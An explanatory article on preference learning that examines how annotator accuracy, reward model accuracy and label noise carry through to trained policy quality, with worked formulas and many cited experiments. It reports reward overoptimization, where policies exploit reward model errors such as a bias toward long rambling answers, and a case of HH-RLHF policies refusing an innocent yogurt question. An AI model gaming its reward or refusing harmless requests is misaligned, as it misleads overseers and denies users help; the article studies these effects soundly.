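# Annotator accuracy, reward model accuracy and the quality of the trained model: how well gains at one stage carry to the next

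## Three stages of preference learning and how each is measured

Preference learning is a family of methods for training a language model from comparisons between answers. A person or another AI system reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives this as a core reason such data works. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three stages. First, annotators label comparisons. A second model, the reward model, then learns to predict the labels by giving each answer a score. Finally, the language model, called the policy, trains to write answers that score well.

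The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the stages differently. It begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good example answers, and includes labelling in the next stage. It also describes how production teams usually keep updating the preference data and the reward model as the policy changes, rather than going through the pipeline only once.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that splitting the work into stages lets developers evaluate the reward model in isolation. This takes far fewer resources than training a policy, so teams often judge their labels and reward models by figures they obtain before any new policy exists. Better figures at these early stages do not always lead to a better final model.

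### From one comparison to a score

Suppose an annotator compares two answers to the prompt "How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge?" Answer A is "three to four days, if it goes in soon after cooking", and answer B is "about two weeks, if the lid is tight". The annotator picks A, which is also the safer advice.

In many labelling interfaces, annotators rate how much better the preferred answer is, on a scale of perhaps five or eight points. Teams commonly reduce this rating to a binary label before training the reward model, as Lambert notes, so "slightly better" and "much better" become the same label. The label is also only relative. If A had read "one week", the annotator might still have picked it over B, and the reward model would have learned from a comparison between two bad answers.

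Suppose the reward model now gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the two scores into a probability that an annotator will prefer A:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}}$$

Here x is the prompt and r is the score. The gap of 0.8 gives a probability of 69%. Only the gap matters: adding ten points to every score would leave the probability unchanged. Training adjusts the reward model so that the labels it has seen become as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of the following loss, given by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*:

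$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right)$$

The loss for the rice example is 0.37. If the annotator had picked B, the same scores would have given a loss of 1.17, and the next update would have moved B's score up relative to A's. The calculation is the same whether or not the annotator was right.

### What the scores do to the policy

The usual training objective rewards high scores and charges the policy for drifting away from the model it started as:

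$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, π_ref. A larger β penalizes this movement more heavily. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes the learned reward model in this formula as a surrogate for an unknown human reward. Drift calls for caution because the reward model learned from a limited set of answers, and its scores are less reliable on answers unlike them.

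A toy policy that can only write A or B, and initially writes A 40% of the time, shows how strongly β affects the result. The policy that maximizes the objective multiplies each starting probability by e raised to the power r/β, then rescales the results to sum to one. A's share rises to 77% with β at 0.5 and above 99.9% with β at 0.1. If the reward model had swapped the two scores, the weaker penalty (β at 0.1) would produce a policy that recommends two-week-old rice almost every time.

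The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N, in which developers sample N answers from the existing policy, score them all and keep the one with the highest score. With N at four, the toy policy would return A 87% of the time, which is the chance that at least one of the four samples is A. Best-of-N takes roughly N times as much compute to answer each prompt, but it leaves the policy unchanged and needs no training run, which makes it a convenient first trial for a reward model. It can only return answers that the existing policy can already write.

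Policy gradient methods change the policy itself. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update raises the probability of answers that scored above the current average and lowers the rest. PPO, RLOO and GRPO are widely used versions. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) works out the dynamics for a simplified policy, in which the push on an answer equals its current probability times its advantage, meaning its score minus the average score. In the rice example the average is 0.72, so A has an advantage of 0.48 and is pushed up by about 0.19, while B is pushed down by the same amount. Because the push is a product, a wrong score on an answer that the policy almost never writes has almost no effect, and if the likely answers all have nearly the same score, the pushes are small and learning is slow.

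Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. It starts from the formula for the best policy given above. Rearranged, that formula expresses an answer's score as β times the logarithm of π/π_ref, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison between two answers to one prompt, the extra term cancels. Putting the result into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss on the policy's own probabilities:

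$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between zero and one. The toy policy that writes A 77% of the time at β = 0.5 gives back exactly the original gap of 0.8. DPO is simpler to run, but the labels act on a fixed set of answers, which may no longer resemble what the policy writes. The developers of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, chose reinforcement learning over DPO so that the reward would act on the policy's own answers. The term for such data is on-policy.

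### Measuring each stage, and the price

Label quality is usually measured by annotator agreement, the share of comparisons on which two annotators, or an annotator and a researcher, prefer the same answer. Annotator accuracy is the share of labels that match the preference the training is meant to capture. If two annotators make independent mistakes and each is right with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so annotators who are right 80% of the time would agree on only 68% of comparisons. Annotators who share a bias, such as favoring a confident tone, can agree on the wrong answer. This raises agreement without improving accuracy, so the formula can't reliably be used to infer accuracy from agreement.

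Checking agreement means paying for some comparisons twice. *The Economics of Alignment*, a personal blog post, estimates 30 to 67 cents per human comparison, so a second label on each of a thousand comparisons would cost a few hundred dollars. Collecting the training data costs far more. Lambert gives about 500,000 dollars for a smaller six-week contract, and adds that teams can end up spending millions on data that never enters a final model. Labels also become less useful as models change, because the most useful ones are for answers from the current family of models.

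Reward model accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which the reward model gives the preferred answer the highest score. For a test set S of pairs, with y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the other:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(r) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-) \in S} \mathbf{1}\left[\,r(x,y^+) > r(x,y^-)\,\right]$$

The indicator **1** equals one when the inequality holds and zero otherwise. In Shang and colleagues' formal definition, y⁺ is better according to the true reward. In practice nobody has the true reward, and they attribute the popularity of accuracy largely to the fact that it can be computed from preference labels instead. But if the labels in the test set are right 80% of the time, a reward model that ranks every pair correctly will score 80%. Accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between scores, so 1.2 and 0.4 count the same as 0.41 and 0.40, although the two pairs would train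 a policy quite differently.

The test takes little compute. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) used 1,024 pairs kept out of training and counted how often the chosen answer scored higher, which takes 2,048 scores and no training of the policy. A sample of this size is fairly coarse, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points either way at 75% accuracy. Comparisons between accuracy figures also need to account for the test format, because guessing gives 50% on pairs but 25% on most of RewardBench 2, where Malik and colleagues ask the reward model to pick one correct answer out of four.

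Policy quality is how good the trained policy's answers are by some measure other than the reward it was trained on. Human votes are the most direct measure. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, members of the public compare answers from two models and vote. Task scores, such as the share of mathematics problems solved, are cheaper where answers can be checked. Where they can't, an AI judge can compare them. *Features as Rewards* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare a model's answers to 999 prompts before and after training, with the order of the answers randomized because judges can favour a position. The trained model won 508 comparisons and the original 491, a difference well within chance. All these measures require a trained policy, and training it accounts for most of the expense, so a team comparing ten reward models by their results has to run the training ten times.

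The training reward is an unreliable measure of policy quality, although using it requires no extra evaluation. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) illustrates the problem. Policies trained heavily for harmlessness on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations about helpful and harmless behaviour, began refusing innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model gave those refusals high scores, while a different reward model, not used in training, gave them low ones.

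Such cases are related to overoptimization, which means training the policy to raise the reward model's score until the gold reward, the score an experiment treats as the truth, levels off or falls. The reward model's score can keep rising throughout, so a rise during training does not rule out overoptimization.

### Surrogate metrics and what people claim for them

A surrogate metric is an early, easily obtained measurement used in place of the outcome of interest. Annotator agreement and reward model accuracy are both surrogates for policy quality, and people often conflate claims about their value that need different evidence.

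The weakest claim is that the metric and the outcome are correlated, so that systems with a higher metric tend to have a better outcome. A stronger claim, about intervention, is that raising a given system's metric will improve its outcome. A team that pays for cleaner labels is relying on the stronger claim, which correlation does not establish, because something else may raise both the metric and the outcome. For example, a laboratory with a strong base model is likely to build from it both an accurate reward model and a good policy, even if the reward model's accuracy contributed nothing to the policy.

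A team with several finished reward models and the budget for one training run needs to know instead how much policy quality it would lose by using the metric to choose between them. This loss, called the selection regret, is the quality of the best policy available minus the quality of the policy that results from the team's choice. Some invented figures show how the metric can lead to a poor choice even when the correlation is very high.

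| Reward model | Accuracy | Win rate of the policy trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| V | 60% | 40% |
| W | 65% | 48% |
| X | 70% | 58% |
| Y | 75% | 64% |
| Z | 80% | 57% |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.84. Yet choosing the most accurate reward model, Z, gives a win rate of 57%, when Y would have given 64%, so the selection regret is seven percentage points. A metric can also order most candidates badly and still have zero regret if it ranks the best one first.

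Medicine has faced this problem for longer. Trials often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as a blood value or a heart rhythm, because waiting for deaths or heart attacks takes years. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a demanding test for surrogates. Baker and Kramer (2003) explain in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* that the test requires the distribution of the true outcome, given the surrogate, not to depend on the treatment. If a doctor already knows a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received should not help predict the outcome.

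The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows what can happen when that condition fails. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with a higher risk of sudden death, so doctors gave survivors drugs to suppress them. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* (Lane and Tinker, 2017) reports that the drugs suppressed the extra beats but more of the patients died. For two of the drugs, Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients, against 26 among 743 on placebo. Baker and Kramer show that even a surrogate that predicts the outcome exactly within both the treated and control groups can be wrong about which group does better, if the relation between surrogate and outcome is steeper under treatment.

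Applied to reward models, Prentice's criterion would require that two models with 75% accuracy lead to equally good policies, whether the accuracy came from more labels, a larger model or a different base model. There is little reason to expect this, because the two models may misrank different pairs, and the analysis by Shang and colleagues implies that the damage from an error depends on which answers the policy is likely to write. They also identify errors that speed up improvement by steering the policy away from mediocre answers it would otherwise keep writing for some time.

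A further complication is range restriction. In the invented table, the correlation of 0.84 comes mostly from the distance between the poor reward models and the decent ones. Among X, Y and Z alone it is −0.13. Three points prove nothing, but the effect is general. If the metric and the outcome have a linear relation with even scatter and a correlation of r, and one keeps only systems whose metric values spread u times as widely as in the full set, the correlation among them becomes

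$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

With r at 0.8 and u at one quarter, r′ is 0.32. The correlation falls even though the metric is no worse, because the candidates differ less in accuracy while the scatter around the line stays the same. Errors in measuring accuracy also make up a larger share of the remaining differences. Laboratories are usually in this position because they discard poor candidates before making the final choice. A correlation computed over reward models ranging from near-random to excellent supports using accuracy to reject the bad ones, but it is weak evidence about which of the last two or three to train on.

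## OpenAI's summary comparisons: annotator agreement and reward model accuracy

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes how OpenAI applied preference learning to the narrow task of summarizing Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, or roughly 35 words. The company collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries, trained reward models on them and then trained policies with PPO. People preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries. The models are obsolete, but the paper's account of its labels is still useful because it records how often annotators and researchers agreed and what happened when the team tried to clean the data.

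### Checking annotators against researchers

An earlier project had produced summaries that annotators rated highly but researchers thought were fairly poor. This time the team used the researchers' judgment as the standard for a good summary and trained annotators to match it. Recruits did a paid trial, and on some comparisons they were told immediately which summary the researchers had picked and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later dismissed the weakest. Before seeing the post, annotators wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it. Then they rated, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better.

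| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Annotators with researchers, on summaries from one baseline model | 77% ± 2 |
| Researchers with each other, on the same kind of summaries | 73% ± 4 |
| Annotators with researchers, estimate for the whole training set | 73% ± 3 |
| Annotators with each other, training set | 72% |
| Majority of three annotators with researchers, where enough labels existed | 77%, up from 72% for one annotator |

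Researchers agreed with each other no more often than annotators agreed with them, so careless annotators can't explain most of the disagreement. Difficulty explains more of it, since two researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. When they discussed a comparison first, agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion may have helped them identify the better summary, or they may only have persuaded each other.

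Combining three labels raises agreement by about as much as it would if annotators' mistakes were independent. If annotators and researchers share the same preferences and make random errors, 72% agreement implies that each is right about 83% of the time. A majority of three such annotators would be right 92% of the time and would agree with an equally accurate researcher on 78% of comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues observed 77%. These figures would not reveal errors that annotators and researchers shared.

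### Why discarding doubtful labels did not help

Because the labels were so noisy, the team tried discarding the worst ones, but this generally lowered reward model accuracy. Low-confidence labels helped less than high-confidence ones, but including them still gave better accuracy than leaving them out. Dropping annotators with poor agreement rates didn't help. The team collected only one label for most comparisons, although three would have been more reliable, because it wanted to cover as many comparisons as possible.

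A simplified calculation shows why this can be sensible. Suppose the reward model has to learn whether people prefer summaries that mention what the poster is asking for, and each label is one vote on that question. If labels are right with probability q, the average vote leans the right way by 2q − 1, while random variation in the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of labels n grows. Dividing the lean by the variation and squaring gives an effective number of labels:

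$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,(2q-1)^2$$

If a team has 700 confident labels that are right 80% of the time and 300 doubtful ones that are right 70% of the time, the confident labels alone are as useful as 252 perfect ones. All 1,000 together are right 77% of the time and are as useful as 292 perfect ones, so adding the doubtful labels helps. If the doubtful labels were right only 60% of the time, the total would fall to 230 and the team should discard the doubtful ones. When the other labels are right 80% of the time, the break-even accuracy for doubtful labels is never higher than 65%, however few of them there are.

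By the same formula, labels are more useful when spread across more comparisons. If annotators are right 83% of the time, 3,000 labels on 3,000 different comparisons are equivalent to about 1,320 perfect labels. Putting three labels on each of 1,000 comparisons and taking the majority is equivalent to about 720. This assumes that the only cost of a new comparison is its label, which is nearly true when a model can write as many summaries as the team wants.

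In practice, neither choice makes a large difference. Doubling the training data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by 1.8. The team never trained one policy on filtered labels and another on unfiltered ones, so its filtering result applies only to the reward model.

### Flipping labels on purpose

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested how well reward models tolerate random label errors. They took four public preference datasets, swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a chosen share of the training pairs, and trained reward models from four base models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They concluded that accuracy holds up until 30 to 40% of the labels are flipped.

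Their figures at 30% are somewhat less reassuring than that, because the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of the accuracy they had reached with the original labels, and guessing already gives 50%. A reward model that started at 75% accuracy and kept 95% of it would still score 71%, but one that started at 70% and kept 79% of it would score 55%, barely better than guessing. The lowest figure, 79%, came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF, and most of the other combinations of model and dataset kept at least 90%.

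Confidence gave way before accuracy did. As the share of flipped labels rose, the probability that the reward models assigned to the preferred answer moved towards one half. This follows from the training loss. If people prefer an answer with probability P and a share f of labels is flipped at random, the probability that best fits the labels is

$$P' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2f)\left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

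With P at 90% and f at 30%, P′ is 66%. The gap between the scores shrinks from 2.2 to 0.66, but the better answer still ranks first, so accuracy does not change. The ranking disappears only when f reaches 50%. In a real dataset, accuracy falls sooner, because a model trained on limited data makes other errors that can easily outweigh a small gap.

Shen and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average difference between a predicted probability and how often the prediction comes true. On one dataset, it fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when they flipped 30% of the labels. The reward model trained on unflipped labels was overconfident, but the drop isn't evidence that flipping labels produced a better one, because a model that gave every pair a probability of one half would have no calibration error on their test. They did not train any policies.

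Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found a similar pattern after flipping labels in HH-RLHF and training reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy. Its average score gap had halved by the time 16% were flipped, and the larger model's had halved at 33%. The random label errors also strengthened the smaller model's length bias, raising the correlation between an answer's length and its score from 0.16 to 0.29 at 30% flipped.

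The effect of label errors depends heavily on which pairs are mislabeled. When Wu flipped a random 30% of the pairs, the smaller reward model changed its ranking on 20% of test pairs. Flipping the 30% with the smallest score gaps changed its ranking on 40%. People are also most likely to err on close pairs, so random flipping probably understates the damage from human mistakes. Wu's only test beyond the reward models was best-of-N selection, and flipping half the labels removed all of its benefit.

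### Scoring a reward model on noisy labels

Errors in the test labels cause a separate problem, because they distort the measurement itself. The test counts a success when the reward model and the label are both right, and also when both are wrong. If labels are right with probability q, and the reward model's errors are independent of the annotators', a reward model with true accuracy a will measure

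$$m = aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

With q at 75%, close to OpenAI's agreement rates, a reward model that is right 90% of the time has a measured accuracy of 70%, and one that is right 80% of the time has a measured accuracy of 65%. The measured difference between two reward models is half the real difference, so detecting it takes more data. Telling 90% from 80% with clean labels takes about 100 pairs for each reward model, while telling 70% from 65% takes about 700.

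One can solve the formula for a, but the answer depends heavily on q, which nobody knows precisely. A measured accuracy of 65% implies a true accuracy of 80% if q is 75%, and 87.5% if q is 70%.

OpenAI dealt with the problem by filtering its test labels, but kept the doubtful ones for training. When choosing between reward models, the team used only labels above a confidence threshold, set for each annotator so that the labels would agree with researchers about 80% of the time. This makes the measurement more precise but the test easier, because people are most confident about clear cases. A reward model's accuracy on clear cases may be a poor guide to its accuracy on close ones.

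When errors are independent and q is above one half, the better reward model still has higher measured accuracy on average, and a large enough test will show which model is better.

### Errors that annotators share

Measured accuracy can rank reward models in the wrong order when annotators make the same mistake for the same reason. Suppose 100 test pairs have 75 correct labels and 25 wrong ones, and every wrong label was chosen because the worse answer was longer and looked more thorough. A reward model that ignores length and ranks 90% of each group correctly has a true accuracy of 90% and a measured accuracy of 70%, as before. A second reward model, which has learned the annotators' preference for length, also ranks 90% of the 75 pairs correctly, but only 20% of the other 25. Its true accuracy is 72.5%, but its measured accuracy is 87.5%, because matching the annotators' mistakes counts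 as correct.

When annotators tend to choose the longer answer even though it is worse, a larger test only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. Collecting more labels for each pair can also make the error more frequent. If each annotator independently picks the longer answer on these pairs 70% of the time, a majority of three will pick it 78% of the time.

Length is a realistic example. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them and checked whether their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher. When the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model scored it higher 63% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76% of the time. The reward model favored longer summaries more than the people whose judgments it was meant to predict.

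Some habits that annotators share are harmless. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) compares random labels with systematic shifts in how strongly annotators rate their preferences. With the shifts, average accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, was between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% without noise. Replacing half the labels with random ones lowered it to 75.7%. An annotator who calls every difference "much better" still picks the same answer, so a shared habit does most harm when it changes which answer annotators pick.

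Shared errors are hard to tell from random ones by looking at disagreement. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged each comparison. On the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Random errors could explain most of this, since four annotators who were each right 83% of the time, with independent errors, would produce about 8%. Jha's test of AI judges gives stronger evidence of a systematic difference between the groups. Three judges each agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by between 4 and 7 percentage points, so a judge's measured accuracy depends partly on whom the developers hired to label the test. Jha did not train reward models or policies.

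### When careful curation raised accuracy

Evidence from 2025 suggests that cleaning labels is worth the money, although OpenAI's experience might suggest otherwise. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources, many with labels from AI systems. Adding 12 million of them without curation did not improve on the initial reward model. If the label errors had been random and the pairs relevant, that much data should have averaged the errors out.

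In controlled comparisons during the first round of curation, the method of checking mattered more than having a person do it. The initial reward model averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks. Human annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised this by 0.4 points. Giving them a description of what a good answer needed raised it by 1.1 points, and the full procedure, which also required them to look up facts and have code run, raised it by 3.2. In a separate comparison, filtering by AI systems without human guidance added 0.1. Looking up a fact can correct a mistake that every annotator would otherwise make, and that a second, similar annotator couldn't correct.

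Liu and colleagues then put some discarded pairs back with their labels reversed, and accuracy rose further. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), which compares methods for cleaning preference data, instead finds that removing suspect labels worked better than flipping them. The two results are compatible if the methods differ in how well they find errors. People agreed with 92% of the reversals made by Liu and colleagues' filter, but with only 57% and 61% when older reward models did the filtering. By the earlier calculation, a label that is right 60% of the time is usually better left out. *Clean First, Align Later* judges the cleaning methods by the models trained on the cleaned data, and it also finds that smaller, cleaner datasets can beat larger, noisier ones.

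Liu and colleagues also trained policies from Llama-3.1-8B. Policies trained with two older reward models averaged 31.6 and 34.4 on four benchmarks, and those trained with two of the new ones averaged 38.2 and 40.9. The policies ranked in the same order as their reward models' average accuracy, and the order held with a second starting model. This gives some support to using accuracy as a surrogate for policy quality, but it does not isolate the effect of curation, because the reward models also differed in size and base model.

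The chip company NVIDIA used a more expensive method. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 comparisons with three to five labels each, using annotators with relevant degrees for science questions and professional experience for programming. They kept the three labels that agreed most and dropped comparisons where even those were far apart, so the very high agreement they report is partly due to the filtering. Their best reward models beat earlier published results by about ten percentage points on two benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The advantage was about five points over the same base model trained on older datasets, and some of that may come from the new dataset's wider range of tasks.

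They then used three reward models to train policies from the same starting model, which scored 62.4 on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts.

| Reward model | RM-Bench accuracy | JudgeBench accuracy | Policy's Arena Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the English data | 79.9% | 73.7% | 87.0 |
| Trained on the multilingual data | 82.4% | 69.4% | 69.8 |
| Earlier NVIDIA model | 70.7% | 66.9% | 80.7 |

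The reward model with the highest RM-Bench accuracy produced the weakest of the three policies, which scored nearly 11 points lower on Arena Hard than the policy from a reward model that was 12 points less accurate on RM-Bench. The reward model with the highest JudgeBench accuracy produced the best policy, but the JudgeBench scores put the other two in the wrong order. Two other tests ranked the policies in the same order as Arena Hard. The training prompts may partly explain these results, since Wang and colleagues trained each policy on prompts from its own reward model's dataset, and the multilingual prompts were a poorer match for Arena Hard.

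## Deliberately wrong labels and what they did to the trained policy

A reward model can keep most of its accuracy after researchers flip a fifth of its training labels, but accuracy is a poor measure of how it scores unusual answers, which may score highest when there are many to choose from. To find out whether wrong labels affect the policy, researchers have to flip some on purpose and evaluate the policy's answers.

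### Flipped labels in AlpacaFarm

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) simulated preference learning cheaply by using language models in place of human annotators. Thirteen simulated annotators, made by giving different prompts to three OpenAI models, compared answers to 10,000 instructions. The answers came from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on example answers. To test the effect of label errors, the team trained reward models with 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of the labels flipped and used each one to select answers by best-of-N. Simulated annotators without the added errors then compared the selected answers with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time.

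The win rate kept rising as N grew when no labels were flipped, and it did not fall when 17.5% were flipped. At 25% and 35%, it rose and then fell, and more flips generally made the fall worse. The experiment covers only four flip rates, so it can't establish a threshold that would hold for other datasets or a larger N.

Reward models trained on human labels produced the same rise and fall. Those trained on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt did not, though GPT-4 also judged the resulting policies, which may have hidden some faults. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other (65% and 66%), so agreement with people did not predict which labels would lead to a fall under heavy optimization. But GPT-4's labels were far more consistent. A new GPT-4 label differed from the majority of three others about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people.

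Dubois and colleagues also had people judge policies trained with PPO. The starting model won 44% of comparisons with Davinci003. The policy trained on simulated labels with 25% flipped won 43%, the one trained on the GPT-4 labels won 50%, and the one trained on human labels won 55%. The flips may not explain the whole difference, because the labels also came from different annotators. In comparisons scored by simulated judges, the policy trained on flipped labels had a win rate ten percentage points higher than the starting model's.

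### Why the win rate turned down

Random errors in the scores slow a policy's improvement, but they need not reverse it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a reward model whose score is the gold reward plus an independent error. If both follow normal distributions with an average of zero, the expected gold reward of an answer with score s is

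$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gold} \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

When the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 has an expected gold reward of 1, and one that scores 4 has an expected gold reward of 2. Half the apparent gain isn't real, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. For gold reward to fall as scores rise, errors must matter more among the highest-scoring answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton think most of these errors arise on answers unlike those in the training data. For example, a reward model that has learned to favor longer answers may keep favoring them beyond the length people like.

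An invented example shows how flipped labels can turn such an error into a downturn. Suppose one answer in five is good, and people prefer a good answer to an ordinary one 95% of the time. One answer in a thousand is a long ramble that the reward model wrongly scores 2 points above an ordinary answer. With clean labels, a good answer scores 2.9 points above an ordinary one, and so above the ramble. If 25% of the labels are flipped at random, the reward model that best fits them scores a good answer only 1.0 point above an ordinary one. Assuming the flips leave the error about rambles unchanged, a ramble now scores highest whenever one is among the samples.

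The samples include at least one ramble 1.6% of the time when N is 16 and 64% of the time when N is 1,024. The chance of at least one good answer is already 97% at 16, so the extra samples mostly add opportunities to pick a ramble. The problem would barely lower the reward model's measured accuracy, since only about one random test pair in 500 would contain a ramble. In practice, the error may also grow, as the smaller reward model's length bias did in Wu's experiments.

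In Wu's best-of-N test, the reward models' own scores for the selected answers kept rising up to N = 64, even for the model trained with half its labels flipped, so the scores did not reveal the wrong labels.

### How a better reward model moves the peak

Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one with the higher gold reward. They then trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels and used each to optimize a policy of 1.2 billion parameters, both with best-of-N and with PPO. They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so d is about 1.4 when N is 16 and 2.4 when N is 1,024. Two formulas describe the gold reward:

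$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly errors reduce it as the distance grows. Their values differ between the two methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

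The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gold reward is α²/4β. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the peak is at about N = 150, and the gold reward there is 1. Lowering β to 0.2 moves the peak to about N = 1,400 and raises the gold reward there to 1.25. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), so its peak is even more sensitive to β.

Larger reward models had a lower β and produced a higher gold reward. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the data improved the gold reward, but making four passes over the same data didn't. A larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance.

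This is good evidence that better reward models can produce better policies. The experiments varied the reward model's size or its data while holding the policy fixed, so a stronger base policy can't explain the gains. They also weakly support using a test of the reward model as a surrogate for testing the policy. Reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons seemed to withstand best-of-N about equally well, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. Unlike accuracy, loss depends on the size of the gap between scores.

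All these labels matched the gold reward, so a downturn can happen without wrong labels, but wrong labels make it come sooner. The AlpacaFarm reward models trained on unflipped labels may also have had a peak, at a larger N than the team tried.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-N experiment with newer models, including a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and sampled up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The peak gold reward rose linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 11%. They also derived a limit on the KL divergence at which optimization is still useful. This limit grows with log M, so a team with few labels should stop optimizing early.

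They then drew the labels at random from Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of them, mostly on close pairs. The same formula still fitted, though slightly less closely. Its constants can differ, so the fit doesn't show that the noisy labels led to equally large gains. They didn't train any policies.

### Policies trained directly on flipped labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how wrong labels affect the trained policy. They used DPO to train T5-Large (770 million parameters) on Reddit summaries and on conversations about helpful behavior. They labeled the pairs with a gold reward model of 11 billion parameters and made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong. The same gold model compared the trained policy's answers with those of the starting model.

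When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, each increase of ten percentage points in wrong labels lowered the policy's win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The policy still beat its starting model more than half the time with 45% of the labels wrong, but not with 50%.

The earlier formula for the effective number of labels helps explain why the damage accelerates. Each label is worth 64% of a clean one when 10% are wrong at random, 16% at 30%, 4% at 40% and 1% at 45%. When data is plentiful, losing most of the labels' value does little harm, because extra data improves the policy only slightly. As the error rate approaches 50%, the policy has almost nothing left to learn from.

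In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play nine video games using a reward model learned from up to 6,800 comparisons of short clips. Their human annotators mislabeled 5 to 10% of comparisons. When the researchers added errors at these rates to simulated labels, performance fell little in most games but significantly in Montezuma's Revenge. The number of useful labels may also explain this drop. Players rarely score points in that game, so most pairs of clips contain no information about how to score, and the reward model depends on a small number of informative labels.

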